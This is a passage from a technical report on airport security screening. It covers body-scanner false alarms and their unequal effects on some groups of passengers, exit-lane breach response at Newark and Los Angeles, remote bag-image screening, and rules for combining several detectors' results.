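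| Notice | Staff must explain the technology, its conditions and the right to decline before the scan | The 2016 rule's summary mentions no equivalent duty |

The EU rules on storage and identity apply to both software and human reviewers. They protect passengers, but they also prevent anyone from checking an image later to see why the software passed a particular person.

Passengers have a firmer right to decline a body scan in the EU than in the US, because TSA can require some people marked for enhanced screening to be scanned. According to Islands' travel article *Can You Opt Out Of The Full-Body Scanner At The Airport?*, when a US passenger does decline, an officer of the same gender pats them down, in a private room if the passenger wishes.

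TSA first estimated that opting out of the body scan takes 80 seconds per passenger, then raised the estimate to 150 seconds to include the wait for an officer of the right gender. If a lane has only one man and one woman available for pat-downs, a passenger who opts out may have to wait while the officer they need resolves an alarm.

Screeners in the US must resolve an alarm, but they have some choice about how, and can sometimes replace part of the touching with another check. Procedures GAO described in 2022 let passengers pat down their own loose-fitting headwear, including religious headwear. A screener then checks the headwear with a hand-held metal detector and tests the passenger's hands for explosive residue. Since June 2022, screeners have also been able to repeat a scan when the alarm is in a sensitive area and the passenger says the screener chose the wrong gender setting.

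### Why false alarms fall unevenly

In laboratory tests that GAO analysed in 2014, the software had a higher false alarm rate for overweight and obese people than for people with a normal body mass index. The rate was also higher for people wearing turbans or wigs. TSA had set a maximum false alarm rate, but exceeding it was not grounds for rejecting a scanner, so a buyer could accept a machine that performed poorly for some groups.

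GAO visited four airports for its 2022 report. Supervisors at all four, and screeners in all 12 discussion groups, had seen the scanners alarm frequently on passengers who were transgender, wore religious headwear or had coarse hair. Screeners said heavy braids were also a problem, particularly for Black women. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress in 2019 that turbans made extra screening virtually certain for Sikhs, and that other passengers drew conclusions when they saw it.

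The sex setting caused a different kind of error. Before each scan, the screener judged the passenger's gender by eye and pressed a pink or blue button. If that guess did not match the passenger's body, the software could treat ordinary anatomy as a possible threat and direct the screener to the chest or groin.

TSA's procedures make the metal detector the main alternative for people who cannot raise their arms or stand in the scanner. But disability organisations told GAO that wheelchair users had to have a pat-down and sometimes waited a long time for an officer of the same gender.

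Applying the same rule to every alarm still produces unequal searches when error rates differ between groups. Some screeners told GAO that none of this was discrimination because they follow such a rule, and they may be right about their own motives. The extra searches also add little security. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scanner alarms on 95% of people carrying a threat, 10% of harmless passengers in general and 80% of harmless passengers in turbans. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a threat by 9.5 for most passengers but by only about 1.2 for someone in a turban, so it gives the screener almost no information about that person.

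GAO found that TSA had not collected the data needed to know whether its practices sent some groups to extra screening more often. It did not conclude that TSA discriminates. From 2016 through 2021, passengers filed 34,542 complaints alleging discrimination, and racial profiling or discrimination was the most common ground each year. These complaints do not settle the question, because they cover the whole checkpoint and TSA kept the records in separate systems, so it could not analyse how many it had upheld.

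The number of complaints probably also understates the problem. In a 2015 survey by the National Center for Transgender Equality, about 6,300 respondents, or 43% of those who had gone through airport security in the previous year, reported at least one problem there related to their gender identity or expression. The following year, TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers. The survey covered more than scanner alarms, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it, but a gap this large suggests that most people who have a problem never complain to TSA.

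### What the 2023 software changed

In June 2023 TSA finished installing a new algorithm on scanners at about 340 airports. It was meant to detect more threats, raise fewer false alarms and replace the pink and blue buttons with a single "scan" button. An early trial at two airports had led to more groin pat-downs, but TSA said it had fixed this and that later tests showed no statistically significant increase.

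GAO reported that roughly 27% of passengers received a pat-down at about 20 airports where TSA checked the update in May and June 2023, compared with about 52% in the previous year's assessment. For a scanner handling 150 passengers an hour, that is about 40 pat-downs an hour instead of 78. A TSA official told Congress that the algorithm had cut the false alarm rate by 50%, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*.

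The two figures agree well, but they measure different things. Passengers also get pat-downs when they decline the scanner or when TSA selects them at random. In its laboratory tests, TSA counts an alarm on a forgotten object, such as a harmless item left in a pocket, as correct, even though it leads to a search. TSA's sample of airports also varies from year to year, which may account for part of the change, but a fall this large is hard to explain without the new software.

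Who benefited is less clear, because an update can lower the average rate while increasing the disparity between groups. Suppose that 5% of passengers belong to a group that the scanner flags 80% of the time, both before and after the update. If the overall rate falls from 52% to 27%, the rate for everyone else must fall from about 51% to 24%. Members of the group would have been 1.6 times as likely as others to have a pat-down before the update, and would be 3.3 times as likely after it.

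TSA has not published figures that would rule this out. Its new data form records whether a passenger has a disability, but GAO mentions no field for headwear, hair or gender identity. GAO's recommendation that TSA assess whether its screening complies with its own policies against discrimination was still open in August 2024. Officials planned to study the rate and causes of false alarms and compare them with complaints. Removing the buttons should help transgender passengers, because screeners no longer have to guess, but the published averages do not show by how much.

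### The scanners installed since December 2025

Atlanta's airport has been replacing all its body scanners with the QPS201, made by the German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz. The new machines went into use in December 2025. By January 20, 2026, the airport had installed 17 and planned to add 12 more by the end of March, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta hit TSA record in 2025 with 30 million passengers* (2026). Security Today's *TSA Awards Rohde & Schwarz Contract for Advanced Airport Screening* (2026) reports that TSA ordered the same model for selected airports in cities hosting World Cup matches.

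TSA qualified the model in 2022 (Passenger Terminal Today) and bought some units in 2023. Rohde & Schwarz (2023) called it the first new body scanner the agency had qualified and bought in more than a decade.

Passengers stand between two panels with their arms down, and the scan takes milliseconds. This should suit people who can stand but cannot raise their arms, who often had to go through other checks with the older scanners. Screeners still see only a symbolic figure, so they have no more information than before for resolving an alarm.

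TSA's director for Georgia told the Atlanta newspaper that the machines are faster and that adjustments to their algorithms over time can reduce false alarms. No independent figures are public for their hit rate, false alarm rate or pat-down rate at US airports. The false alarm rate will probably affect the queue more than the scan's speed. If 27% of passengers need a one-minute pat-down, pat-downs average 16 seconds of staff time per passenger, and halving the number of pat-downs would save 8 seconds. A faster scan can save at most the few seconds the old one took.

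Test results for one version of the algorithm may not hold for the next. After each major update, TSA could repeat its 2023 count of pat-downs at Atlanta and record the results separately for the groups whose false alarms prompted the complaints.

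## Cameras, remote image rooms and the control centre

A screener who resolves a body-scanner alarm is next to the passenger and can check the marked spot directly. People away from the lane make other decisions. A control-room operator may learn of an intruder from a camera, and a screener in a back office may judge a bag without seeing its owner. Both depend on the information they receive, and their decisions have no effect until someone at the scene carries them out.

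### From a video alert to an empty concourse

An exit lane is the passage through which people leave the sterile area. TSA's *Exit Lane Access Control* divides it into zones. The warning zone is on the public side, and the transition zone is the lane itself. Anyone who crosses from the lane into the sterile area has committed a breach. Most US airports still rely on a guard at an open lane. Of the 449 airports TSA counted, 121 had exit-lane technology. About half of the installed technology was portals with at least two doors and several kinds of sensor, and a fifth was video software that supports a guard.

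*Exit Lane Strategies and Technology Applications* (Bender, Entrekin and colleagues, 2021), a guide funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, describes how exit lane monitoring systems pass on an alert. When someone in the public hall walks towards the lane, software detects the movement in the warning zone, and a recorded voice tells the person to turn back. Many airports don't involve the control room at this stage. If the person carries on into the lane, the software alerts the control room and may show the nearest camera's view on the operator's screen.

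The operator then has to decide whether this is an intruder or a passenger who has turned round to pick up a dropped glove. If it looks like a breach, the operator sends police or airport staff, and some systems can send pictures to their phones. If the police or staff find the person at once, the matter usually ends there. Otherwise it goes to whoever has the legal power to stop screening or clear the terminal. That official needs to know whether the person got in, what they look like, which way they went and whether anyone has kept them in view.

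The order then has to go back to screeners, gate staff, airlines and police. Some airports have shortened this process by also stopping the trains between terminals when the guard presses the breach button at the exit lane.

An alert alone rarely keeps an intruder out. Bender and colleagues report that a lane typically has one to three alarm zones, each about 10 feet long. At a walking pace of 4.5 feet a second, a person crosses three zones in less than seven seconds, before most operators could assess the image and call anyone. TSA therefore lists prevention as a separate function from alerting. Doors that close when sensors detect wrong-way movement give the operator time, although they must still let other passengers out and should not trap them with the intruder.

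### How many alerts an operator can handle

An airport with 500 cameras that each raised two false alerts a day would have 1,000 false alerts a day, or one every 86 seconds on average. The table shows the case where a single operator handles them all, they arrive at random around the clock and every check takes the same time.

| Time to check an alert | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the check starts |
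|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 35% | 8 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 69% | 68 seconds |
| 80 seconds | 93% | Over 8 minutes |

The operator with 60-second checks has less time to spare than a manager might think from the middle column alone. In the 68 seconds before that operator looks at the picture, an intruder can walk about 300 feet. Real alerts also bunch when the terminal is busy. If half of them came in the busiest six hours, one would arrive every 43 seconds during that period, and the same operator would fall steadily further behind.

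Nearly all the alerts would be false. If ten people a year entered the wrong way and the software detected nine, about one alert in 40,600 would be correct. Bender and colleagues warn that frequent false alerts can make staff respond slowly or ignore them, much as screeners dismiss explosives alarms.

An operator judging a video alert has one advantage over a screener judging an explosives alarm, because a video clip usually shows whether somebody walked the wrong way. Letting operators dismiss video alerts from the picture is therefore reasonable, provided that the system replays the seconds before the alert, since a live view opened a minute later may show an empty corridor.

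Adding operators would shorten the wait, but limiting which cameras send them alerts is cheaper. If only 20 exit-lane cameras sent alerts, each at the same rate of two a day, the operator would get one every 36 minutes. The other cameras could log events for later review. Bender and colleagues also report that airports with several levels of alert have fewer breaches that may cause major disruption, though they give no figures.

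Airports can prevent some false alerts by addressing their causes. One airport traced a series of them to an escalator, whose evenly spaced steps produced a moving pattern in the digital image. Many airports recalibrate their cameras every few months because daylight changes with the seasons.

### Live pictures and recordings at Newark

Operators use live pictures to act while something is happening. Recordings are used to establish what happened, who was involved and where they went. An airport needs both, but a camera may provide only one.

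On January 3, 2010, a man entered the sterile area of Terminal C at Newark Liberty International Airport through an exit lane. Most of the times below come from ABC News' *Newark TSA Security Officer Walked Away from Post* (2010). The time the man left comes from HeraldNet's *Airport video shows security guard leaving post*, and the time of confirmation comes from ABC News' *TSA Doesn't Control Airport Security Cameras*.

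| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | The man enters |
| 5:23 pm | A bystander tells the TSA officer at the lane |
| About 5:40 pm | The man leaves by another exit |
| 6:40 pm | TSA tells the Port Authority, which runs the airport, that its cameras are faulty, and asks Continental Airlines for footage |
| After 7 pm | TSA confirms the breach and screening stops |
| 7:45 pm | The concourse is empty and a four-hour search begins |

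The warning reached TSA within two minutes, and Continental's cameras had recorded the whole event, but 77 minutes passed before TSA asked for the footage. HeraldNet reported that the checkpoint camera was streaming live video without recording it, and that the search for other footage delayed notifying the police on site by about an hour. By the time TSA confirmed the breach, the man had been gone for more than an hour. Staff still had to clear the concourse because he could have left something behind or handed it to someone.

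Three organisations split responsibility for the cameras. The Port Authority owned the faulty ones, TSA was supposed to notice when they failed, and the airline owned the set that worked. A camera that streams but doesn't record looks normal to anyone watching the screen, so the daily check should include retrieving a clip. Their agreement should also say who can obtain footage from each camera, and how quickly.

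TSA also waited for proof before it stopped screening. A procedure could instead require staff to treat a reported breach as real if nobody can confirm it or rule it out within a set time, such as ten minutes. Some stoppages would turn out to be unnecessary, but they would be short, and staff would have a smaller area to search than they would two hours later.

Newark later replaced the rope at the lane with glass partitions, put two officers at exit lanes and wrote a plan for containing breaches, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Transportation Security Administration's Efforts To Identify and Track Security Breaches* (2012). The inspectors also found a communication failure between airports and headquarters. Only 42% of the breaches in local files at six airports appeared in TSA's national incident system under any category, so headquarters could not use the system to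 see whether similar breaches were happening at several airports. TSA accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations.

### A call without a location at Los Angeles

On November 1, 2013, a gunman killed a TSA officer and wounded three other people in Terminal 3 of Los Angeles International Airport. The official review, Los Angeles World Airports' *Active Shooter Incident and Resulting Airport Disruption* (2014), describes how word of the attack spread.

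The first alert came at 9:19 am from a "Red Phone", a direct line from the checkpoint to the airport police. Someone picked it up and dropped it while fleeing. The dispatcher heard shouting and gunshots, but the system did not show which phone the call came from. At 9:20 an airport employee called the police on a mobile phone and told them the shooting was in Terminal 3. Officers had the gunman in custody about five minutes later.

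The review found no delay in getting help to the scene. This was partly because the employee knew the airport police's own number. An ordinary emergency call from a mobile phone on the site went first to the California Highway Patrol, which had to relay it. The review recommended caller identification for the Red Phones. An audit found that some of these phones, and some panic alarms elsewhere in the airport, did not work properly. A panic device should transmit its location as soon as someone lifts or presses it, since that person may not be able to speak.

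The people managing the wider emergency got information more slowly. Operations staff, maintenance, police and TSA worked together in the airport's coordination centre, with access to all the airport's cameras. The centre's duty manager learned of the shooting from a police radio channel he happened to be monitoring. Staff then saw on the live cameras that passengers were running onto the airfield, so they closed the neighbouring taxiway and sent buses to collect them.

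But the duty manager also had to open a separate emergency operations centre, and at first staffed it with people from the coordination centre, who left their workstations for another room just as calls were increasing. The first automatic notifications went out at 9:25, only to a limited group. The second, wider round did not go out until 10:54, and some messages went to the wrong people because the contact lists were out of date.

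More than 20 agencies responded, many with radios that could not communicate with airport police radios. Senior commanders from the city's police and fire departments arrived without knowing exactly where the airport police had set up their command post. The review recommended merging the two centres, so that staff would keep doing their usual jobs in an emergency while others came in to take command. It also recommended making one unit responsible for all notifications.

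In 2016, false reports of a gunman caused another emergency at the airport. In *New Technology, Security Enhancements Critical in Response to False Active-Shooter Reports*, the operator, Los Angeles World Airports, credited its investment since 2013 and said the joint command had communicated regularly with the operations centre. This is the operator's own early assessment, but it addresses one of the weaknesses the first review identified.

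The location, functions and technology of a security operations centre depend on how the airport works, according to National Safe Skies Alliance's *PARAS 0043 Project Summary*. A drill can reveal more than a floor plan, for example by timing how long an officer takes to reach the right place after someone lifts a checkpoint phone and says nothing.

### Reading bag images away from the lane

A screener normally sits beside an X-ray machine and sees only the images from that machine. With centralised image processing, a network sends each image from several machines to an available screener. The bag waits until the screener's decision reaches the lane, which then releases the bag or diverts it to a search. *Centralised image processing* (Kuhn, 2017) describes three layouts at European airports, with screeners at the lanes, in a room close to the checkpoint or in a room further away.

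Pooling the images saves time because one screener no longer sits idle while another has a queue. In an invented example, four lanes each send 240 images an hour, and an image takes 10 seconds to view on average. The example assumes that images arrive at random and that viewing times vary widely (an exponential distribution).

| Arrangement | Share of time spent viewing | Average wait for an image |
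|---|---|---|
| Four screeners, each with one lane | 67% | 20 seconds |
| Four screeners sharing all lanes | 67% | 3 seconds |
| Three screeners sharing all lanes | 89% | 24 seconds |

An airport can use the benefit to shorten waits or to reduce staff. If it reduces staff, each screener has a much heavier workload.

Alarm-only viewing makes pooling almost unavoidable. In the earlier example with both explosives and APID software, screeners saw 150 of every 1,000 harmless bags. At 240 bags an hour, a screener tied to one lane would view images for about six minutes an hour. One screener could cover six such lanes with about 36 minutes of viewing an hour.

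Screeners in a remote room also escape the noise and impatient passengers at the lanes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affected performance at a European airport where the same screeners worked in both settings. The study used two years of results from threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into the images of real bags. The final data covered 1,482 screeners and 642,035 projected threats. Noise averaged 65 decibels at the lanes and 32 in the remote room.

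Screeners missed about 13.1% of the projected threats at the lanes and 11.9% in the remote room. The hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, which means about 9% fewer misses. When screeners missed a threat in the remote room, they had looked at the image for about 0.6 seconds longer than when they missed one at the lanes. If they also spent that much longer on harmless bags, which the system did not time, viewing would take ten more minutes per 1,000 bags.

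Latscha and colleagues suggest that the hit rate may have been higher simply because screeners with no queue in sight were more willing to stop a bag. The data can't show whether this is right or whether screeners became better at telling threats from harmless items, because the system did not record false alarms. If the false alarm rate at the lanes was 5% and screeners followed the curve that Sterchi and colleagues estimated for professional screeners, a greater willingness to stop bags could explain the whole gain with a false alarm rate of about 6% in the remote room. That would mean roughly 12 extra searches per 1,000 bags, or a little over half an hour of work at three minutes each.

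The quiet room did not prevent fatigue. Hit rates fell similarly in both settings as a session went on, and they fell more steeply when screeners had more images per minute, which is a reason for caution about using pooling to cut staff. But the decline over a normal session of about 20 minutes was small compared with the differences between screeners. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of one standard deviation between screeners was about five times as large as the effect of the room. Latscha and colleagues therefore expect better selection and training to raise detection more than remote rooms would.

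The study is also limited because it covered one airport with two-dimensional images, the settings may have differed in lighting as well as noise, and Schwaninger is again among the researchers. But it compared the same people on real shifts in both places, so it is more convincing than a laboratory test with students.

### What TSA means by remote screening

In June 2026 TSA started a remote screening pilot for Boston Logan International Airport. Passengers on some JetBlue and Delta flights go through security at a terminal in Framingham, Massachusetts, and take a bus directly to the secure side of the airport (TSA, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the site is about 25 miles from Logan and uses the same equipment and officers as the airport. Despite its name, the pilot is unrelated to remote image rooms. TSA named Los Angeles, Atlanta and New York's JFK as its other remote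 screening locations.

Framingham moves the whole checkpoint away from the terminal, so the screener can still see the passenger and talk to the person searching the bag. The bus link needs protection because passengers must stay separate from unscreened people and items until they reach the terminal.

Screeners already check images of checked bags remotely for some flights to the United States. Under International Remote Baggage Screening, they do this while the plane is in the air, so some connecting passengers do not have to collect their luggage and check it in again on arrival. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, listed routes from London Heathrow and Seoul to Atlanta, and from Seoul to Minneapolis–St. Paul and Detroit. On long flights like these, a screener has hours to consider a doubtful image or ask a colleague. The flight carrying the bag still depends on screening at the departure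 airport, because the remote check happens after takeoff.

For cabin bags, TSA has so far described plans and demonstrations of remote screening. In June 2022 DHS and a scanner manufacturer sent CT images from Cape Cod Gateway Airport to officers elsewhere in nearly real time, according to Transportation Today News' *DHS S&T demonstrates remote screening capabilities for airport security checkpoints*. In 2025 TSA said it was working on a system that would let officers at one airport review images from another. This could help small airports, where screeners have a few busy periods a day and little to do between them. But several airports would then depend on the same network, so each would need enough trained people on site to keep some lanes open if the connection failed.

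### What the searcher needs to know

A remote screener can't point at a bag or lean over to explain what looked wrong. The searcher still has to open the right bag and find the item, so a poor hand-over can cancel the benefit of screening in a quiet room. Suppose searchers find 95% of the threats in bags stopped by screeners at the lanes. If they found less than 93.8% of the threats in bags stopped from the remote room, the gain that Latscha and colleagues measured would disappear.

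The message therefore has to replace the conversation:

| Information sent with the bag | How the searcher uses it |
|---|---|
| Tray number and a photograph of the tray | To open the right bag |
| Scanner image with the suspicious area marked | To know where to start |
| Source and type of concern, such as an explosives alarm or a possible knife seen by the screener | To choose a check that can resolve it |
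| Anything else in the image that the screener could not identify | To avoid stopping after the first item |
| A direct line to the screener | To ask when the contents do not match the image |

Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025) describes new lanes where cameras automatically photograph the contents of each bin and a display shows the photograph beside the X-ray image. This helps prevent mix-ups in which the searcher opens a harmless bag while the suspicious one goes back to its owner. At a checkpoint that stops 50 bags an hour, one mix-up in every 500 hand-overs would mean about one every ten hours.

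The searcher needs to know the type of concern because different concerns require different checks. A searcher who knows only that the screener stopped the bag might find a harmless metal object, assume it was the cause and never run the trace test that an explosives alarm requires. The message should also leave out guesses such as "probably a charger", which could encourage a careless search.

A bag marked for further screening must stay out of the passenger's reach until the searcher has recorded a result. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that failures to isolate such bags had caused security incidents at Newark and other airports, and that Newark had taken steps to prevent them. In a lane with automatic diversion, the conveyor can isolate the bag, and the software can hold the tray until any question about it is resolved.

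The screener who stopped the bag should also receive the search result, with a photograph of what the searcher found. Screeners at a lane can look over their shoulder to see the result, but those in a remote room may view hundreds of images a shift without learning whether they were right about the objects they stopped.

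## Combining several detectors into one verdict

A searcher who opens a bag may have several results that conflict. For example, the explosives software may have raised an alarm, but the remote screener saw nothing suspicious and the trace test found no residue. The airport needs a rule, set in advance, for combining such results into one decision. With the same two detectors, an airport can find nearly all threats under one rule and little more than half under another.

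### "Any", "all" and stages in series

Under an "any" rule, staff stop a bag if at least one detector alarms. Under an "all" rule, they stop it only if every detector alarms. Suppose detector A has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and detector B has rates of 70% and 5%. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples in this section.) If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Then

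"any" hit rate = 1 − (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂)

"all" hit rate = H₁ × H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are the two hit rates. The same formulas give the false alarm rates.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms at one threat per million bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 10% | 1 in 125,000 |
| B alone | 70% | 5% | 1 in 71,000 |
| Any | 94% | 14.5% | 1 in 154,000 |
| All | 56% | 0.5% | 1 in 8,900 |

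The "any" rule raises the hit rate only if both detectors look for the same threat. Adding explosives software to APID software, for example, increases false alarms without making the lane better at finding knives. A lane with five detectors for five different threats, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would flag about 23% of harmless bags.

With three detectors, an airport can also stop a bag when at least two of them alarm. If each detector catches 80% of threats and flags 10% of harmless bags, and their errors are independent, this rule catches about 90% of threats and flags 2.8% of harmless bags. The third detector only has to examine bags on which the first two disagree, including 18% of the harmless ones.

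Many systems work in stages, with a second detector examining only the bags on which the first alarmed. If the second detector can clear those bags, staff stop a bag only when both detectors alarm, so the verdicts match those of the "all" rule but require fewer tests. The order of the detectors affects only the workload. B examines 100 of every 1,000 harmless bags if A goes first, while A examines 50 if B goes first.

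The earlier formula for software and screeners, H × c + (1 − H) × u, applies to any two stages. H is the first stage's hit rate, c is the share of its true alarms that the second stage upholds, and u is the share of its misses that the second stage finds. If the second stage can only clear bags, u is 0 and the combined hit rate is H × c, which cannot exceed H. If the second stage examines only the bags that the first one passed, and can only add alarms, c is 1 and the combined hit rate is H + (1 − H) × u, which cannot fall below H. Both limits hold whether or not the stages' errors are independent. A buyer considering an extra stage should therefore ask which bags it examines and whether it can clear them.

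Some procedures contain unplanned clearing stages. If staff may rescan an alarmed bag and release it when the alarm disappears, each repeat is another chance to clear a threat. Suppose 95% of A's true alarms recur on each repeat scan. After one repeat, the hit rate falls from 80% to 76%, and after three it is below 69%. The procedure should limit the number of repeats or send the bag to a different kind of check.

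An "all" rule can still detect threats well if the airport also lowers the detectors' thresholds. On the simple signal-detection curve used earlier, A could reach a 90% hit rate with a 20% false alarm rate, and B could reach the same hit rate with a 19% false alarm rate. In series, they would find 81% of threats and flag just under 4% of harmless bags, whereas A alone finds 80% and flags 10%. When a later stage will clear false alarms, the first detector should flag bags more readily than it would if it worked alone.

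### When detectors make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, and separate test results for each detector cannot confirm it. For A and B, everything depends on how many of A's misses B finds:

"any" hit rate = 80% + 20% × u.

If the two machines' errors are independent, B finds its usual 70% of the threats that A misses (u = 70%), and together they find 94% of all threats. If B finds only 35% of the threats that A misses, the total is 87%. If it finds none of them, the total is 80%, the same as A alone.

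When A finds every threat that B finds, the "all" hit rate rises from 56% to 70%. The "any" and "all" hit rates always add up to 150%, the sum of the two detectors' own rates, so more overlap lowers the "any" rate by as much as it raises the "all" rate.

False alarms can overlap as well. If B alarms only on harmless bags that also set off A, the "all" rule has a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 0.5%. Used as a second stage, B would clear only half of A's false alarms instead of 95%. A buyer should therefore ask for both machines to be tested on the same bags, with a count of the bags that both got wrong.

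Detectors that measure different physical properties are less likely to share mistakes. The National Research Council's *Fusion of Security System Data to Improve Airport Security* (2007) discusses several such detectors for checked bags. CT measures how strongly contents absorb X-rays, while X-ray diffraction measures how their atoms are arranged. Neutron analysis identifies the elements present, and quadrupole resonance responds to the surroundings of atomic nuclei. Two CT machines measure the same property even if they come from different manufacturers, so they are more likely to share mistakes.

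A screener who reads the scanner's image is even less independent, because an object the software misses may look harmless to a person for the same reason. If the screener has also seen the software's verdict, the second judgement depends directly on the first. Suppose a screener working without software finds 60% of threats. If the screener's errors were independent of A's, the two together would find 92% under an "any" rule. If the screener finds only 30% of the threats A misses, because there was no alarm, the two together find 86%.

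To get a more independent reading, an airport would have to record the screener's decision before displaying the software's result, then combine the two by a fixed rule. This only works if screeners view every image, and both the screener and the software could still misjudge the same hard images. It also prevents screeners from using the software's result to improve their own decisions, though the experiments with automated aids suggest that few people do this well.

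### Merging scores instead of alarms

A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because a detector reports "no alarm" both when the evidence falls just short of its threshold and when there is no evidence at all. Software can keep that information by merging the detectors' scores and applying one threshold to the combined score.

One way to combine detectors is to convert each reading into a ratio of how likely it is from a bag with a threat to how likely it is from a harmless bag. If the detectors' errors are independent, the software multiplies these ratios to get a merged score. For example, the alarm threshold might be 6 for each detector and for the merged score.

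| | Ratio from A | Ratio from B | "Any" rule | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bag | 5 | 5 | Pass | 25, so stop |
| Second bag | 7 | 0.2 | Stop | 1.4, so pass |

Moderately suspicious readings from two different detectors, as with the first bag, are stronger evidence than one reading just over the threshold. For the second bag, detector B's reading almost cancels out detector A's.

The next table shows the estimated gain for detectors A and B, with each method compared at the same false alarm rate. The estimates assume independent errors and the same simple curve as before.

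| False alarm rate | A alone, threshold adjusted | Yes-or-no rule | Merged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 86% of threats | 94% ("any") | 98% |
| 0.5% | 33% of threats | 56% ("all") | 68% |

Overlap also reduces this gain. If the random variation in the two scores were correlated at 0.5, the merged score would detect about 92% of threats at the higher false alarm rate, instead of 98%.

The National Research Council's 2007 committee compared the same methods on two simulated detectors with almost uncorrelated readings, holding the false alarm rate at 20%.

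| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| First detector alone | 45% |
| Second detector alone | 67% |
| Any | 42% |
| All | 83% |
| Merged scores | 92% |

The "any" rule did worse than either detector alone. Under this rule the detectors' false alarms add up, so each needed a stricter threshold to keep the total at 20%. The ranking can change, however. When the committee added random noise to the readings, "any" did better than "all" in one of its examples. Only 12 of the simulation's 31 cases had a target, and the gap between merged scores and the "all" rule was a single target. The committee sensibly recommended a formal analysis of the particular detectors before TSA chose a method.

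An airport can get part of the benefit by using one signal to set the threshold for another. According to the National Research Council, at least two models of CT scanner then in use could change their sensitivity from bag to bag, so a code on the luggage tag could trigger a more sensitive scan of some passengers' suitcases. Suppose the scanner normally has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and the airport raises these to 90% and 19% for the 2% of passengers marked for closer screening. The overall false alarm rate would rise only to about 7.2%. The hit rate would improve by 15 percentage points, but only for threats in those passengers' bags.

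The committee also wanted to include people's observations. An officer could enter a code for unusual behaviour, which would not trigger an alarm alone but could when combined with a near match on a watch list and a bag alarm that staff had cleared. The committee required that the observer do better than chance and that the software combine the observation correctly with independent evidence. GAO later found that TSA had no valid evidence that most of its behavioural indicators met the first requirement. The committee warned that gathering all this information about passengers in one system could reveal more than most of them would find acceptable.

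### Formats, ownership and approval

Merging requires more preparation than counting alarms. The National Research Council divided the work into three steps:

- Software first converts the readings to common positions, times and scales, with a measured error for each detector.
- It then works out which readings refer to the same object, which is difficult if the contents of a bag have shifted between two machines.
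- Finally, it estimates the probability of a threat.

Yes-or-no rules avoid most of this work. They are also cheaper to maintain, and an airport can replace one machine without rebuilding the whole calculation. Most of TSA's fusion projects in 2007 combined decisions for this or similar reasons, though the committee found that doing so does not necessarily give the best results.

Connecting machines to one screen is a smaller step than merging their data. At a checkpoint in Phoenix, the committee saw metal detectors, CT scanners, trace detectors and cameras linked to a central station. Staff could view all the outputs but still had to combine them in their heads. Buyers who are offered an "integrated" checkpoint should ask whether the software calculates a joint result or only displays the separate ones.

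A National Research Council committee found that manufacturers had built most US airport detectors without planning for them to share data, and that the TSA had given little direction on standards. It contrasted this with chip making, where more than 200 process steps have to work together, so chip makers agreed on common interfaces and refused to buy equipment without them.

TSA has since done much of the work on formats. It developed the first standard for security images with industry in 2010 and has updated it three times, according to ICAO's *Advancing the U.S. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) Open Architecture* (2026), a paper the United States prepared for a regional aviation meeting. An open architecture lets components from different companies work together through shared formats and interfaces. TSA's *Open Architecture* names two foundations: the DICOS format for security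 images and related data, and a software library called OPSL for connecting components.

In July 2022, TSA and ACI EUROPE, the European airports' trade association, announced an agreement to pursue open formats and standard interfaces while protecting intellectual property (TSA, 2022). TSA published a roadmap the following July (TSA, 2023), and *ACI, TSA and partners release inaugural guidance on open architecture* (Bielby, 2023) reported the first joint guidance that November.

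Purchasing has changed more slowly. According to the 2026 ICAO paper, TSA still largely buys self-contained machines with proprietary hardware and software. Manufacturers also dispute how the components should connect. In a presentation, EOS, a European security industry association, reported that manufacturers accept DICOS but have concerns about OPSL's speed, ownership and openness. EOS proposed a free, open-source interface that could replace OPSL or work alongside it.

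A shared format lets one company's software open another company's images, but it does not make their scores comparable. A score of 0.7 from one product may be much stronger evidence than the same score from another. Somebody has to calibrate both products on the same kinds of bags and measure how far their errors overlap. DHS has asked companies for ideas for a shared store of X-ray, CT and body-scanner data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DHS explores cloud data platform for open architecture security screening systems*. The store would help with this work if it included readings of the same bags from several machines.

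### Three stages for a checked suitcase

Checked baggage shows how much detection a series of clearing stages can lose. The image review and the physical search both come after the EDS scan, and each can release a bag. If s is the share of the remaining threats that the search finds,

threats found = H × c × s.

Suppose the EDS has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The screener sends 85% of the true alarms and 30% of the false ones to a search, which finds 90% of the threats that reach it.

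| Stage | Threats still held, out of 100 | Harmless bags still held, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After the scan | 90 | 200 |
| After image review | 76.5 | 60 |
| After the search | 69 | Almost none |

Each stage's detection rate looks good by itself, but together the stages miss 31% of threats. Raising any one stage's rate by five percentage points would raise the overall detection rate from 69% to about 73%, so in this example the airport should improve whichever stage is cheapest.

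A second machine could clear some of the first machine's alarms. The National Research Council outlined a system in which CT alarms on about 30% of bags and other technologies re-examine those bags, with each type of alarm going to the technology best suited to it. Every step before opening the bag could be automatic. The committee expected such pairings to bring the largest near-term reduction in false alarms, though they might be very expensive, take up a lot of space and slow screening considerably. EOS lists X-ray diffraction for resolving alarms as a possible use of open architecture. The National Research Council had already observed in 1999 that if a second EDS resolves the first one's alarms, the screener's decision at the first machine may not be critical.

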